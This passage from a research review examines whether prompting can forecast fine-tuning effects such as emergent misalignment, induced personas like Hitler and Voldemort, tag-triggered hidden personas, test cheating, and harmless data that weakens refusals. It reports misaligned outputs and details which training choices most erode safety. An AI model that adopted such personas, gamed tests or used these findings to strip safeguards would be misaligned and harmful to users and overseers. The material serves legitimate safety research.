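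Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) make a third comparison in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They fine-tuned four models on insecure code, then gave the untuned versions eight openly malicious answers to general questions as demonstrations. The tuned and untuned models received the same test questions, but the demonstrations were not samples of the training data.

| Comparison | Same model? | Same data? | Same questions? |
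|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted Qwen2.5-14B (Liu) and fine-tuned (Rao) | Yes | Same source, eight examples against thousands | No, though the sets may overlap |
| Prompted Qwen2.5-32B (Liu) and fine-tuned (Zhang) | Yes | Same source, eight examples against a full dataset | No, though the sets may overlap |
| Four models prompted and fine-tuned (Li) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Prompted Gemini 3.1 Pro (Liu) and fine-tuned GPT-4o (Betley) | No | No | No |

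The two Qwen comparisons are good evidence that prompt forecasts can miss emergent misalignment. The questions and judges differed, but that seems unlikely to explain why fine-tuning had a clear effect and prompting had none. A sample of eight could be part of the reason. The number of demonstrations is less likely to explain the failures with larger Qwen models, since prompts with 64 or 128 demonstrations also failed.

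There is no comparable evidence on false alarms, because none of these studies fine-tuned Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.1 on the advice that misled them in a prompt. Gemini's 30% could overestimate the effect of fine-tuning, underestimate it or be about right.

Prompting may do better at ranking datasets. In single-set tests on Gemini, misalignment rates were 40% for financial advice, 27% for sports and 5% for medicine. Rao and colleagues chose the financial data because it had produced the strongest misalignment in Turner's fine-tuned models, and it was also the only dataset with a significant effect in *Activation Oracles*. Insecure code had no effect in Afonin's prompts, and in Wang's experiments it misaligned fine-tuned GPT-4o less than bad advice did. So prompting and fine-tuning seem to agree on which datasets cause the most and least misalignment. The evidence is suggestive at best, because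 it comes from different models and only a handful of datasets.

Overall rates can also conceal differences in behavior. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models after fine-tuning on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehavior separately, including deception, flattery and discrimination. Models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate often had quite different mixes of misbehavior. A forecast from prompting could therefore predict the overall rate correctly but not the kinds of misbehavior. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues also warn that reported rates depend on the questions, the judge and the scoring thresholds, which is another reason not to compare Liu's percentages directly with those from other studies.

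### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues propose a different way to forecast harm from the untuned model. They record its activations at the end of each prompt in the training data and average them to get a central point μ. For a test question with activations a, the distance is

d = 1 − cos(a, μ)

The cosine distance is 0 if a and μ point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. For example, if μ is (1, 0), a question with a at (4, 3) has a cosine of 0.8 and a distance of 0.2, while one with a at (3, 4) has a cosine of 0.6 and a distance of 0.4. The prediction is that fine-tuning will make the model's answers more harmful on the first question than on the second.

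The test used 822 questions from real chatbot conversations, all of which could plausibly receive a harmful answer. It covered 12 model-dataset pairs, drawn from six models, the insecure code dataset and Turner's three advice datasets. The Spearman correlation between a question's distance from the training data, measured before training, and the harmfulness of the answer after training averaged −0.73. For the untuned models' answers it was only −0.07, so the questions close to the training data were not simply ones that invite harmful answers from any model.

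This is a forecast in the sense that calculating the distance requires no fine-tuning. But it predicts only which questions the training will affect most, not whether the dataset will cause harm at all. The main version uses only the training prompts, not the responses, so datasets of good and bad medical advice on the same questions would get the same distances.

The correlation of −0.73 probably also overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single question. Li and colleagues sorted the questions by distance, divided them into groups of up to 20 and averaged the harm scores in each group. If they calculated the correlation from these averages, as their description suggests, much of the random variation would have canceled out. Under simple assumptions, a correlation of only −0.23 across individual questions could become −0.73 after averaging in groups of 20. They also report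 the result from each model's best layer, which a forecaster could not identify in advance, though they found the pattern in many other layers.

How open-ended a question is may also be a confounder. More open-ended questions, such as requests for advice, tend to lie closer to the three advice datasets, and they may also give a misaligned model more room to be harmful. This cannot explain the results with insecure code, where Li and colleagues found no strong link between distance and how open-ended a question was.

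Zhang and colleagues found further evidence that the untuned model's activations contain useful information. A statistical model based on the activations for each test question explained 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores after fine-tuning. But it had to be fitted to scores from a model that was already fine-tuned, so it could not have made the forecast before fine-tuning.

Distance also has almost no ability to predict the effects of small changes in wording. When Li and colleagues added a few random tokens to the end of a question, the fine-tuned models' harm scores for that question varied by an average of 51 to 74 points on a 100-point scale. Anyone checking a forecast against a fine-tuned model should therefore try several wordings of each question.

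### The format of the training data

If harm spreads to questions that resemble the training data, rewriting the data should change how far it spreads. Li and colleagues tested this by converting bad medical advice and statements of unusual tastes into programming tasks, and insecure code into advice, keeping the content as close to the original as they could. The code versions produced less misalignment in every case, by 52.5% on average.

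Most tests for emergent misalignment ask open-ended questions in plain language, which look more like requests for advice than like code to complete. This may partly explain why insecure code has a weak effect in fine-tuning. It may also help explain why insecure code had no effect in Afonin's prompts, since Jiao, Gao and colleagues found that demonstrations and gradient steps agreed mainly when the training examples and test questions shared a task and format. A forecaster could test the effect of format by presenting the same content in two formats, although nobody has shown that format affects prompting and training to the same degree.

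Answer length, another surface feature, can also have a large influence. Rao and colleagues first found that a misaligned model recovered after training on only 40 safe financial answers and then resisted attempts to misalign it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, training on harmful answers could misalign the model again. Fine-tuning comparisons therefore need to control for length, as Liu and colleagues did in their prompts.

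### Does fine-tuning produce an evil persona?

A common explanation for emergent misalignment is that bad data leads the model to adopt the persona of someone who would write it. If a villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to give reckless financial advice, acting like a villain helps the model predict the training responses, and it keeps acting like one when the subject changes. A related account treats both demonstrations in the prompt and training examples as evidence that updates the model's beliefs about which persona to express.

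Wang and colleagues found support for this explanation inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into simpler features, to compare the model before and after fine-tuning. One feature, which is active on quotations from morally questionable characters, became more active in all the misaligned models they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The fine-tuning therefore seems to work at least partly by strengthening a general malicious persona in GPT-4o.

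Li and colleagues object that a general persona should affect all questions, near and far. To test this, they induced malicious behavior in untuned models with either a system prompt or the eight malicious demonstrations. They then compared the correlations between distance and harm in these prompted models with the correlations in models fine-tuned on insecure code.

| Model | Fine-tuned | Malicious system prompt | Malicious demonstrations |
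|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Average | −0.75 | −0.08 | 0.43 |

On average, the prompted personas did not show the pattern found after fine-tuning, but the models differed widely. With the system prompt, Olmo's correlation was as strong as after fine-tuning, while Gemma's was strong in the opposite direction.

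A more serious problem with the comparison is that Li and colleagues appear to have measured every distance from the insecure code, which the prompted models never saw. We have no particular reason to expect the influence of eight malicious answers to fade with distance from an unrelated programming dataset. The result shows that instructing a model to be evil is different from training it on insecure code, but it provides little evidence about a model prompted with the insecure code itself.

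Their other objection is based on the model's activations. Earlier work had suggested that training on different harmful datasets shifts a model's activations in similar directions, as expected if they all produced the same persona. Li and colleagues confirmed this for pairs of advice datasets, but in Olmo the directions for medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated, with a cosine of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction from its activations reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%. This is stronger evidence against a single shared persona, at least in that model.

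Supporters of the persona explanation can reply that a persona doesn't have to be active all the time. *Conditional misalignment* describes models that learn "conditional personas", which appear only in contexts that resemble the training data. GPT-4o trained on a mix of ordinary recipes and poisonous fish recipes behaved normally on standard questions but gave some malicious answers when the same questions mentioned fishing or the sea. If a persona is more likely to appear when a question is closer to the training data, harm should decline with distance from that data, as Li and colleagues found.

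Costa and Vicente offer another reply, that fine-tuning may not only change which persona a model prefers but also damage its ability to portray personas. They asked models to answer a morality questionnaire in the role of 100 different people. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o chose the most extreme ratings 73% of the time, up from 19%, and answered less consistently when asked the same question twice in the same role. A system prompt that asks for an evil character would not cause this damage, so prompted and fine-tuned models could behave differently even if both had shifted toward a malicious persona.

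The persona explanation can fit most of the evidence if the persona is conditional and weakens as questions become less similar to the training data. But this version is harder to test, because it makes much the same predictions as ordinary generalization from similar examples. For forecasting, it would be more useful to prompt each model with samples of the actual training data, measure how far each test question is from those samples, and check whether harm declines with distance as it does after fine-tuning.

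## Biographical facts and a change of persona

Prompting has come closest to forecasting fine-tuning when the training data consists of facts about a famous person. Putting a few harmless facts about Adolf Hitler in the prompt makes several untuned models answer as Hitler, much as fine-tuning on such facts does. But prompting fails to predict the persona changes that some other datasets cause in training.

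### Narrow data, broad personas

Jan Betley and colleagues published the weird-generalization datasets, including the set of old bird names, in December 2025. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports that a model trained on the bird names may claim that the United States has 38 states, as it had in the 1880s. Another dataset trains a model to answer like the protective robot in the film *Terminator 2*. When told that the year is 1984, the setting of the first film, the model behaves like that film's killer instead.

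*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a version of the German-cities dataset. The dataset's questions ask for a place related to a number, and the answers are names such as Danzig, the German name for Gdańsk. The data contains no nationalist text, but a model trained on it produces text about German nationalism and Nazi-era history unprompted.

The Hitler dataset has 90 questions with first-person answers about topics such as birthplace, daily habits and favorite music. The answers identify him only when taken together. A model trained on them takes on his identity and also gives different answers to questions about ethics and everyday life, some of them harmful. Betley's group also made datasets about US presidents and Israeli dishes.

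### Six facts are enough

For *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi's group put the Hitler facts in the prompt of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They measured identity by asking the model for its name, birthplace, parents' names and year of birth. They measured alignment with five unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world and whom it would invite to a dinner party.

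The model identified as Hitler half the time with about six biographical facts in its prompt, and nearly always with 15. Its alignment scores also fell.

| Test questions | Alignment with no facts | Alignment with facts |
|---|---|---|
| Five main questions | 92 | 53 |
| Broader set of 38 questions | 91 | 74 |
| Emergent-misalignment questions in the broader set | 91 | 68 |

The fall is smaller on the broader set because many of its questions, especially those about AI and society, give the model little opportunity to express Hitler's views. The researchers also put Llama's alignment at only 20% to 30% with 32 facts and don't explain how this fits with the score of 53, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

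OpenAI's GPT-4.1 took on the identity almost as readily, leveling off at about 90%, but its alignment fell only to between 70 and 80. GPT-4.1 was, however, more susceptible than Llama to the Terminator data. With one example and the year 1984 in its prompt, it gave evil answers about 44% of the time, and with more examples the rate leveled off at 70% to 79%. Llama reached about 30% with 32 examples. So a model's response to one persona is a poor predictor of its response to another.

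Facts about Lincoln, Washington and Franklin Roosevelt also worked. After 32 examples, 40% to 60% of answers related to the president. Kim, Berczi and Ududec later tested nine personas on thirteen models and found that models identified as the persona more than 50% of the time after three to ten facts. Harmless personas caused almost no misalignment, while models given harmful personas expressed those personas' characteristic views on unrelated questions up to 80% of the time. A long list of personal facts is therefore not enough by itself to make a model misbehave.

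### Adding up evidence

The researchers explain the sudden switch with a formula from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. It treats a prompt as evidence about which persona should answer. Let c be the new persona, c′ any other way of answering and x the examples in the prompt. By Bayes' rule,

p(c | x) / p(c′ | x) = [p(c) / p(c′)] × [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

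The left side is the odds on the new persona after the examples. The first factor on the right is the prior odds, before any examples, and the second is how much better the new persona predicts the examples. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which Bigelow and colleagues model as

log-odds = b + γN¹⁻ᵅ

Here b is the log of the prior odds, N is the number of examples, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α makes each further example count for less. The probability of the persona is 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)).

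Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 of answering as Hitler, so b is −6.91, and that α is 0. Suppose each fact multiplies the odds by √10, or about 3.16, which adds 1.15 to the log-odds, so every two facts multiply the odds by ten. The last column shows the result with α at 0.5 and γ at 2.82, chosen so that the switch still comes at six facts.

| Facts | Log-odds, α = 0 | Probability, α = 0 | Probability, α = 0.5 |
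|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.91 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | −4.61 | 1% | 5% |
| 4 | −2.30 | 9% | 22% |
| 6 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 8 | 2.30 | 91% | 74% |
| 10 | 4.61 | 99% | 88% |

When α is 0, the first two facts add as much evidence as the fifth and sixth, but they raise the probability by only one percentage point, compared with 41 for the later pair. A prompt forecast with two demonstrations would show almost no change, even though the model is already a third of the way to switching. Trying several values of N makes this mistake less likely.

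The switch comes where the log-odds reach zero, at

N* = (−b / γ)^(1/(1−α))

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B, using up to 128 yes-or-no answers typical of personas such as a psychopath or a narcissist. They also pushed the model toward or away from each persona by adding a vector to its activations, which the formula represents as a change in b. The predicted probabilities correlated with the measured ones at 0.98, even for vector strengths left out of the fit.

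The fit is impressive, but the researchers had to estimate b, γ and α from the prompted model's answers, so the formula can't predict the effect of a new dataset until someone has put examples from it in a prompt. Bigelow and colleagues also didn't fine-tune any models. Berczi's group added the assumption that training shifts the same log-odds by changing b.

The formula doesn't explain why the model adopts a whole persona instead of learning separate answers to separate questions. Berczi's group appeal to a Bayesian version of Occam's razor, which favors one broad explanation over many narrow ones. If each isolated exception to normal behavior has a prior probability of 1 in 100, ten unrelated exceptions have a prior probability of 1 in 10²⁰. A persona with a prior of 1 in 1,000 that predicts all ten answers is a far more likely explanation.

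### The same account of training

*The persona selection model*, by Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, gives a similar explanation of training. A language model first learns to imitate many characters from its training text. Later training favors one of them, the Assistant, the character that answers users. More formally, training on a pair (x, y) gives more weight to personas that would answer x with y and less to those that would not. The text in a prompt then adjusts this weighting further.

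On this account, training on archaic bird names makes the Assistant more like a nineteenth-century speaker who would use them. The persona explanation of emergent misalignment is based on the same reasoning.

This account gives a better reason than the regression proofs do to expect prompting and fine-tuning to agree, at least on questions far from the examples. If both methods favor the same persona, they should change the answers on every subject where that persona differs from the Assistant, even if they use different algorithms. But Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a model's behavior its persona explains.

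### Personas behind a trigger

Betley's group had also hidden the Hitler persona behind a formatting trigger, and Berczi's group reproduced this without training. Half the examples in the prompt were Hitler facts between start and end tags. The other half were untagged answers from a normal assistant, such as one explaining that an AI has no birthplace. Llama almost always identified as Hitler when the test question had tags, and stayed closer to its usual persona when the tags were absent. Moving the tags to the assistant's answers reversed the pattern.

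For this kind of data, a prompt forecast can detect a conditional side effect, but only if the forecaster includes the trigger in some of the questions. In a real dataset, the trigger might be something nobody has noticed, such as a date or a customer's name.

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on tagged Hitler facts and then put normal assistant answers in its prompt. The rate at which the model identified as Hitler fell from 60% to zero when these answers had the tags, but rose to 72% when they did not. The researchers suggest that the model keeps separate beliefs for tagged and untagged text, so normal untagged answers make the tags an even clearer sign of Hitler. Trying to repair this model with ordinary examples could therefore strengthen the hidden persona.

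### Reversing the change with normal answers

If training and prompting move the same log-odds, demonstrations of normal behavior in the prompt should be able to undo the effects of training. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the untagged Hitler facts for five epochs (passes through the data), then prompted it with normal assistant answers.

| Training | Identified as Hitler before normal answers | Share of lost alignment recovered |
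|---|---|---|
| Two epochs | 71% | 68% |
| Five epochs | 99% | 14% |

They conclude that early training shifts the prior only slightly, while later training shifts it too far for a prompt to overcome. The identity rates fit this explanation. A rate of 71% corresponds to log-odds of 0.90, and 99% corresponds to 4.60, about five times as far from even odds. Reaching even odds after five epochs would take five times as many normal answers if each counted equally, but about 26 times as many if α were 0.5. This is a rough check, since the recovery figures measure alignment rather than identity.

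The one anomaly was that after one or two epochs of training, the first four to eight normal answers made the model more likely to identify as Hitler. The researchers think this happened because the question-and-answer format resembled the training data and affected the model before the content of the answers did. If so, the format was itself evidence for the persona, and the simple formula leaves that evidence out.

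These runs also allow an unusually close comparison between a prompt forecast and its outcome, because both used the same model, facts and identity questions. When prompted, GPT-4.1 leveled off at identifying as Hitler about 90% of the time. The fine-tuned model did so 71% of the time after two epochs and 99% after five. Prompting predicted the direction correctly and the size fairly closely, but the 28-point change between two and five epochs was larger than the forecast's error at either stage (about 19 and 9 points).

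### Cities, dishes and birds

Prompting with the German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names produced essentially no change of persona, even with 90 examples. Berczi's group therefore reproduced the effect with only three of Betley's six datasets, those on Hitler, the Terminator and the presidents. Fine-tuning changes the persona with all six, so predicting a change for every dataset would have been more accurate than relying on prompting. Measuring how often prompting wrongly predicts a change would require testing it on similar datasets that don't change the persona in fine-tuning.

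The researchers suggest that a prompt works only when its examples point to a coherent character who is common in the model's pretraining text. Hitler and the Terminator are such characters, while lists of dishes or cities may not suggest anyone in particular. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Fine-tuning on the bird names does produce a nineteenth-century persona, so the model must have something like it available.

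Alternatively, each example may provide only weak evidence. If an old bird name multiplied the odds by 1.05, 90 names would multiply them by about 80. A model that started at odds of 1 to 1,000 would have only a 7% chance of showing the persona. With α at 0, about 142 names would bring it to even odds, but with α at 0.5 and the same γ, it would take roughly 20,000. If so, a longer prompt should eventually work. A forecaster could also look for a small early rise in the probability of answers such as "38 states" before the model gives one.

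A third explanation is that the model finds a simpler rule. All the bird questions have the same form, so "give the old name of the bird" accounts for every answer as well as a nineteenth-century speaker does. However many examples there are, they provide no evidence for the rule over the speaker or for the speaker over the rule. The Hitler questions cover too many subjects for such a simple rule. This explanation leaves open why fine-tuning goes beyond the rule, but the changes fine-tuning makes to a model's features could be the reason.

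Nobody has run the experiments that would separate these explanations. One experiment would put several hundred or several thousand bird names in a prompt. Another would mix bird names with old spellings, prices and place names, so that no single naming rule could account for all the examples.

### How deep a prompted persona goes

A reader who tried to repeat the Hitler experiment pasted 15 facts into a single message, and Llama sometimes discussed the person they described instead of answering as that person. Berczi's group replied that they had seen similar behavior, and conceded that persona induction from a prompt "is largely role-play". The model often infers that the user wants it to play a character and then tries to identify that character. The group added that, in early experiments, personas from fine-tuning seemed deeper.

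A prompted model that is only role-playing can still forecast the effects of fine-tuning if it behaves as the fine-tuned model would. In *Personascope*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that the two can behave differently. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 the persona of Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, in several ways, including fine-tuning and putting 32 examples in a prompt. With either of these methods, the model introduced itself as Voldemort. But when asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the prompted model refused, while the fine-tuned one suggested finding compromising secrets. Across the researchers' tests of harmful behavior, examples in the prompt had little effect.

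A two-sentence system prompt naming Voldemort reproduced the fine-tuned model's behavior much better. It matched or exceeded ordinary fine-tuning on every measure of identity, though fine-tuning still produced more misalignment on some tests. To forecast this way, a developer would first have to work out which persona the data suggests. How well the method works also depends heavily on the model, since Claude Haiku 4.5 barely changed when given examples and resisted even the system prompt.

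The wording of a test can also change these results. When the researchers replaced leading questions with open ones, the fine-tuned Voldemort justified its claims to modern knowledge 55% of the time, down from 94%.

However, fine-tuned personas are not always deep. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained a truth probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to separate true statements from false ones. They gave Llama 3.3 70B historical personas and checked how the probe scored false claims that each figure would have believed. For Charles Darwin, one such claim was that light travels through an invisible medium called the ether.

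Fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers moved these claims only 5% of the way from the typical score of a false statement to that of a true one. System prompts and biographical facts also had little effect. But in an emergently misaligned model, false claims that denied or praised historical atrocities moved 28% of the way. That model defended its false claims 56% of the time when challenged, compared with 14% for the fine-tuned historical personas.

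So fine-tuning, like prompting, can produce role-play rather than a deeper change. For historical characters, both can produce a performance that the model soon abandons under questioning. Sturgeon and colleagues caution that their probe may partly measure how plausible a statement sounds. They also kept a system prompt naming the character when they tested the fine-tuned models, so part of the performance may have come from that prompt.

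### The prompt used in training

Even a complete copy of the training pairs may not be enough for a forecast, because the instructions used with them in training can change what the model learns. In inoculation prompting, developers use this effect to keep a model from picking up a bad trait by adding an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the bad behavior.

Marks and colleagues explain this as a change in what the training data implies about the Assistant. Suppose that, without being asked, a malicious programmer would insert a security flaw 50% of the time and a helpful programmer would do so 1% of the time. Seeing an unrequested flaw then multiplies the odds that the programmer is malicious by 50. If the user asked for the flaw and both programmers would comply 90% of the time, seeing the flaw leaves the odds unchanged.

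Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh, in *Research note on window shifting training*, measured a similar effect on answer length. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the same answers with different instructions in the training prompts. The model's later answers became longer when the instructions asked for shorter answers than those in the data, and shorter when the instructions asked for longer ones. When the training answers were a quarter as long as those the instruction would normally produce, the trained model's answers became about half as long.

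A forecast made without the instruction would be the same in every case, so it would get the direction wrong in some. But the instruction does not always matter. In a second experiment, Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh trained GPT-4.1 on honest solutions to programming problems whose tests contained an error. Cheating fell sharply, by about the same amount whether or not the training prompts encouraged it.

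*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu et al., October 2026) proposes a way to predict how far a trained behavior will spread to other prompts. It suggests that a model has a default persona, which influences its answers under every system prompt, and local personas that appear only under particular ones. Training under a prompt close to the default should change the default persona and so spread the behavior widely, while training under an unusual prompt should mainly affect that context.

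They fine-tuned two small models to show four behaviors, such as mentioning goblins or flattering the user, under 15 system prompts each. This gave 120 trained models. For each one, they calculated

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

After Llama-3.1-8B learned to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned them 60.1% of the time under that prompt and 50.5% of the time under other prompts, a difference of only 9.6 percentage points.

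Before training, they had also measured how far each system prompt moved the model's activations from their default. Greater distance was associated with narrower spread (average correlation 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama). To test whether distance caused the narrowness, they first trained Qwen to answer under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would by default. When they then taught it to cheat on programming tests under that prompt, narrowness fell from 18.5 points to about zero.

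A developer can measure this distance without fine-tuning, but the distance predicts only which training prompts will spread a behavior more widely than others. It doesn't predict what the model will learn, and Zhao and colleagues warn against treating it as a precise estimate of how widely the behavior will spread.

They also found that inoculation prompting can be unreliable in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts. Under the default prompt, it reduced the share of programming problems on which Qwen cheated from 41.8% to an average of 23.3%, with wide variation between runs. Under the system prompt used in the ordinary training, the rate fell only from 49.8% to 42.7%.

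A better prompt forecast would attach the training instruction to each demonstration and leave it off the test question, as the tag experiments did with their tags. None of these studies tested whether this reproduces the effect of inoculation. Other training choices, such as which layers to train, have no counterpart in a prompt. Mukherjee and colleagues found that training only a model's later layers can teach it unsafe behavior inside the training domain while producing less of it elsewhere.

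## Ordinary instruction data that weakens refusals

Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a chat model answer harmful requests that it used to refuse. Reading the training examples doesn't reveal the risk because none of them looks objectionable, and putting them in the model's prompt may not give much more warning. In the closest experiments, harmless demonstrations in the prompt mostly left refusals unchanged or strengthened them. However, literature searches found no study that measured refusals both with a harmless dataset in the prompt and after fine-tuning on it.

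### Refusals before and after training

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca and on Dolly, a similar collection of everyday instructions with answers. They made one pass over the data, then had GPT-4 judge the models' answers to harmful requests in 11 categories. The table gives the percentage of answers it judged harmful.

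| Model | Dataset | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |

Higher learning rates and smaller batches (fewer examples per training step) generally made the damage worse. Mixing examples of refusals into the data only partly helped. After fine-tuning on Alpaca with 500 of these examples added, GPT-3.5 Turbo still gave harmful answers 19.7% of the time.

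He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, asked which harmless examples weaken a model's refusals most. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on sets of 100 examples and tested it with 520 harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, the model gave no fully harmful answers.

| Training examples | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Random Alpaca examples | 13.0 |
| The same kind of random examples, with answers rewritten as lists | 55.5 |
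| Alpaca requests for lists | 39.4 |
| Alpaca maths questions | 56.3 |
| Alpaca examples most similar to harmful data, by two measures | 66.5 and 71.0 |
| Openly harmful examples | 65.8 |

Changing only the layout of the answers quadrupled the rate. A forecaster who tidies the formatting before pasting samples into a prompt might therefore remove the feature that matters. The results also varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 8.6 points on an average of 13 for random examples.

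The choice of examples can also limit the damage. Fine-tuning on 100 random examples from a set of school maths problems led to harmful answers 41% of the time, compared with 19% for the 100 examples least similar to harmful data. The model's accuracy in maths was about the same either way.

### Newer models and cheaper training

In newer models, the outcome depends heavily on how the developer trains. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on Alpaca data. They compared training all the weights with LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources because it trains only small added matrices. The last column shows Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gives 25%.

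| Training | Llama, unsafe answers (%) | Qwen, unsafe answers (%) | Llama, MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.3 | 68.6 |
| 100 examples, all weights | 75.4 | 63.6 | 55.0 |
| 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4 | 4.5 | 68.2 |
| 5,000 examples, all weights | 71.2 | 57.9 | 28.0 |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8 | 9.1 | 65.3 |

The runs that trained all the weights used a learning rate two and a half times the officially recommended one that Qi, Zeng and colleagues used for Llama 2. After 5,000 examples, Llama's general knowledge was barely above guessing, and a careful developer would have noticed the decline and discarded the model. The LoRA run on 5,000 examples is more worrying in practice, because the model lost many of its refusals while its MMLU score fell by only three points.

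Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, also found that a little LoRA training does no harm. Llama-3.1-8B's average harmfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 1.01 before training on 100 plain Alpaca examples and 1.00 after. But LoRA does not protect refusals on every dataset. *RefusalGuard* (2026), which proposes a training method that preserves refusals better, reports that LoRA training on school maths made the same Llama model and Gemma-2-2B substantially less safe, though training on harmful data reduced their safety more.

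Gentler training of all the weights had a small effect on Qwen3-14B, a 2025 model. In *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), its rate of unsafe answers to attack-style requests rose from 40.75% to 44.85% after training on harmless Alpaca data. The forecast from the untuned model's activations was 52.1%. When the harmless data included discussions of safety, the rate rose only to 41.85%. Training on secure code raised it to 47.85%, slightly more than training on insecure code did (45.4%).

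These newer results all come from open models with at most 14 billion parameters. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that much larger models might behave differently.

### Refusal in the first few words

One proposed cause is that chat training mainly changes the opening words of an answer, so a small disturbance there can undo a refusal. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then started answers for the base model, which has had no chat training, with the opening words of a refusal. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the wording.

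Let p be the probability that an answer opens with a refusal, a the chance of harmful content after any other opening, and b the chance after a refusal. The overall rate of harmful answers is then

(1 − p)a + pb

Suppose a model gives harmful answers 1% of the time when it opens with a refusal and 60% of the time when it doesn't. If it opens with a refusal 98% of the time, about 2% of its answers are harmful. If training lowers that 98% to 60% and changes nothing else, about 25% are harmful.

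The evidence that harmless data works this way is indirect. Qi, Panda and colleagues found that, in training on harmful examples, the opening words had the highest loss and the largest gradients, and they argued that harmless data acts on the same weakness. Training on lists teaches a model to begin with "1." instead of an apology, He and colleagues suggest. This fits their result for rewritten answers. A chat model already assigns high probability to its usual openings for ordinary answers, so training on those answers changes the openings little, whereas an unexpected "1." produces a larger gradient.

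Training can also make refusals deeper. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order of the examples in preference training, which teaches a model to favor the better of two answers. The new order suppressed the 20th to 100th tokens of unsafe answers 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training did. If harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals because they are shallow, models trained this way should keep more of their refusals after it.

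A prompt can change a model's opening words without stopping it from refusing. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) used equal numbers of harmless and harmful demonstrations and began every demonstrated answer with "Answer:". After these demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B began 86.9% of its refusals of harmful requests with "Answer:", but Gemma-4-31B almost never did. A forecast made by prompting could therefore reproduce the new opening that fine-tuning causes but miss the loss of refusals.

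### Forgetting

Another explanation is that further training overwrites what the model learned in safety training. This would account for the large effects of the learning rate and LoRA, since both affect how far the weights move. It also fits the fall in Llama's general knowledge.

If a model forgets its safety training, it should start to behave more like the pretrained model it came from. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 320 harmful questions, mostly with models trained on bad advice. The fine-tuned models' scores correlated with the pretrained model's at about 0.3, so the pretrained model's scores accounted for only about 9% of the variation between questions. Forgetting may contribute to the change, but the models did not simply revert to their pretrained behavior.

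The models also seem to retain much of what they need to refuse. Guo and colleagues found that activations associated with refusal still grew stronger through the layers of the fine-tuned Llama, but those associated with compliance became even stronger. After the 100-example runs, training on only ten safety examples brought the rate of unsafe answers back to zero. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) describes a similar pattern in models that take speech and other sounds as input. These models could still detect harm but refused less often.

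Guo and colleagues conclude that training on harmless data disconnects the model's recognition of harm from its refusal, and that the fault lies at the end of the network. Copying the final layer's activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of its preference for refusing. This result is weak evidence, and less convincing than the quick recovery, because the final layer's activations directly determine the next word. Copying them should restore the original preference wherever the damage occurred.

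Reading a prompt leaves the weights as they were, so it cannot cause forgetting or break a connection between layers. It might still reduce the influence of chat training for the length of a conversation. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, measured this influence by running the same text through each layer of a chat model and the matching layer of its base model. If P is the sum of the base layers' outputs and F the sum of the differences, the contribution of chat training is

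‖F‖ / (‖P‖ + ‖F‖)

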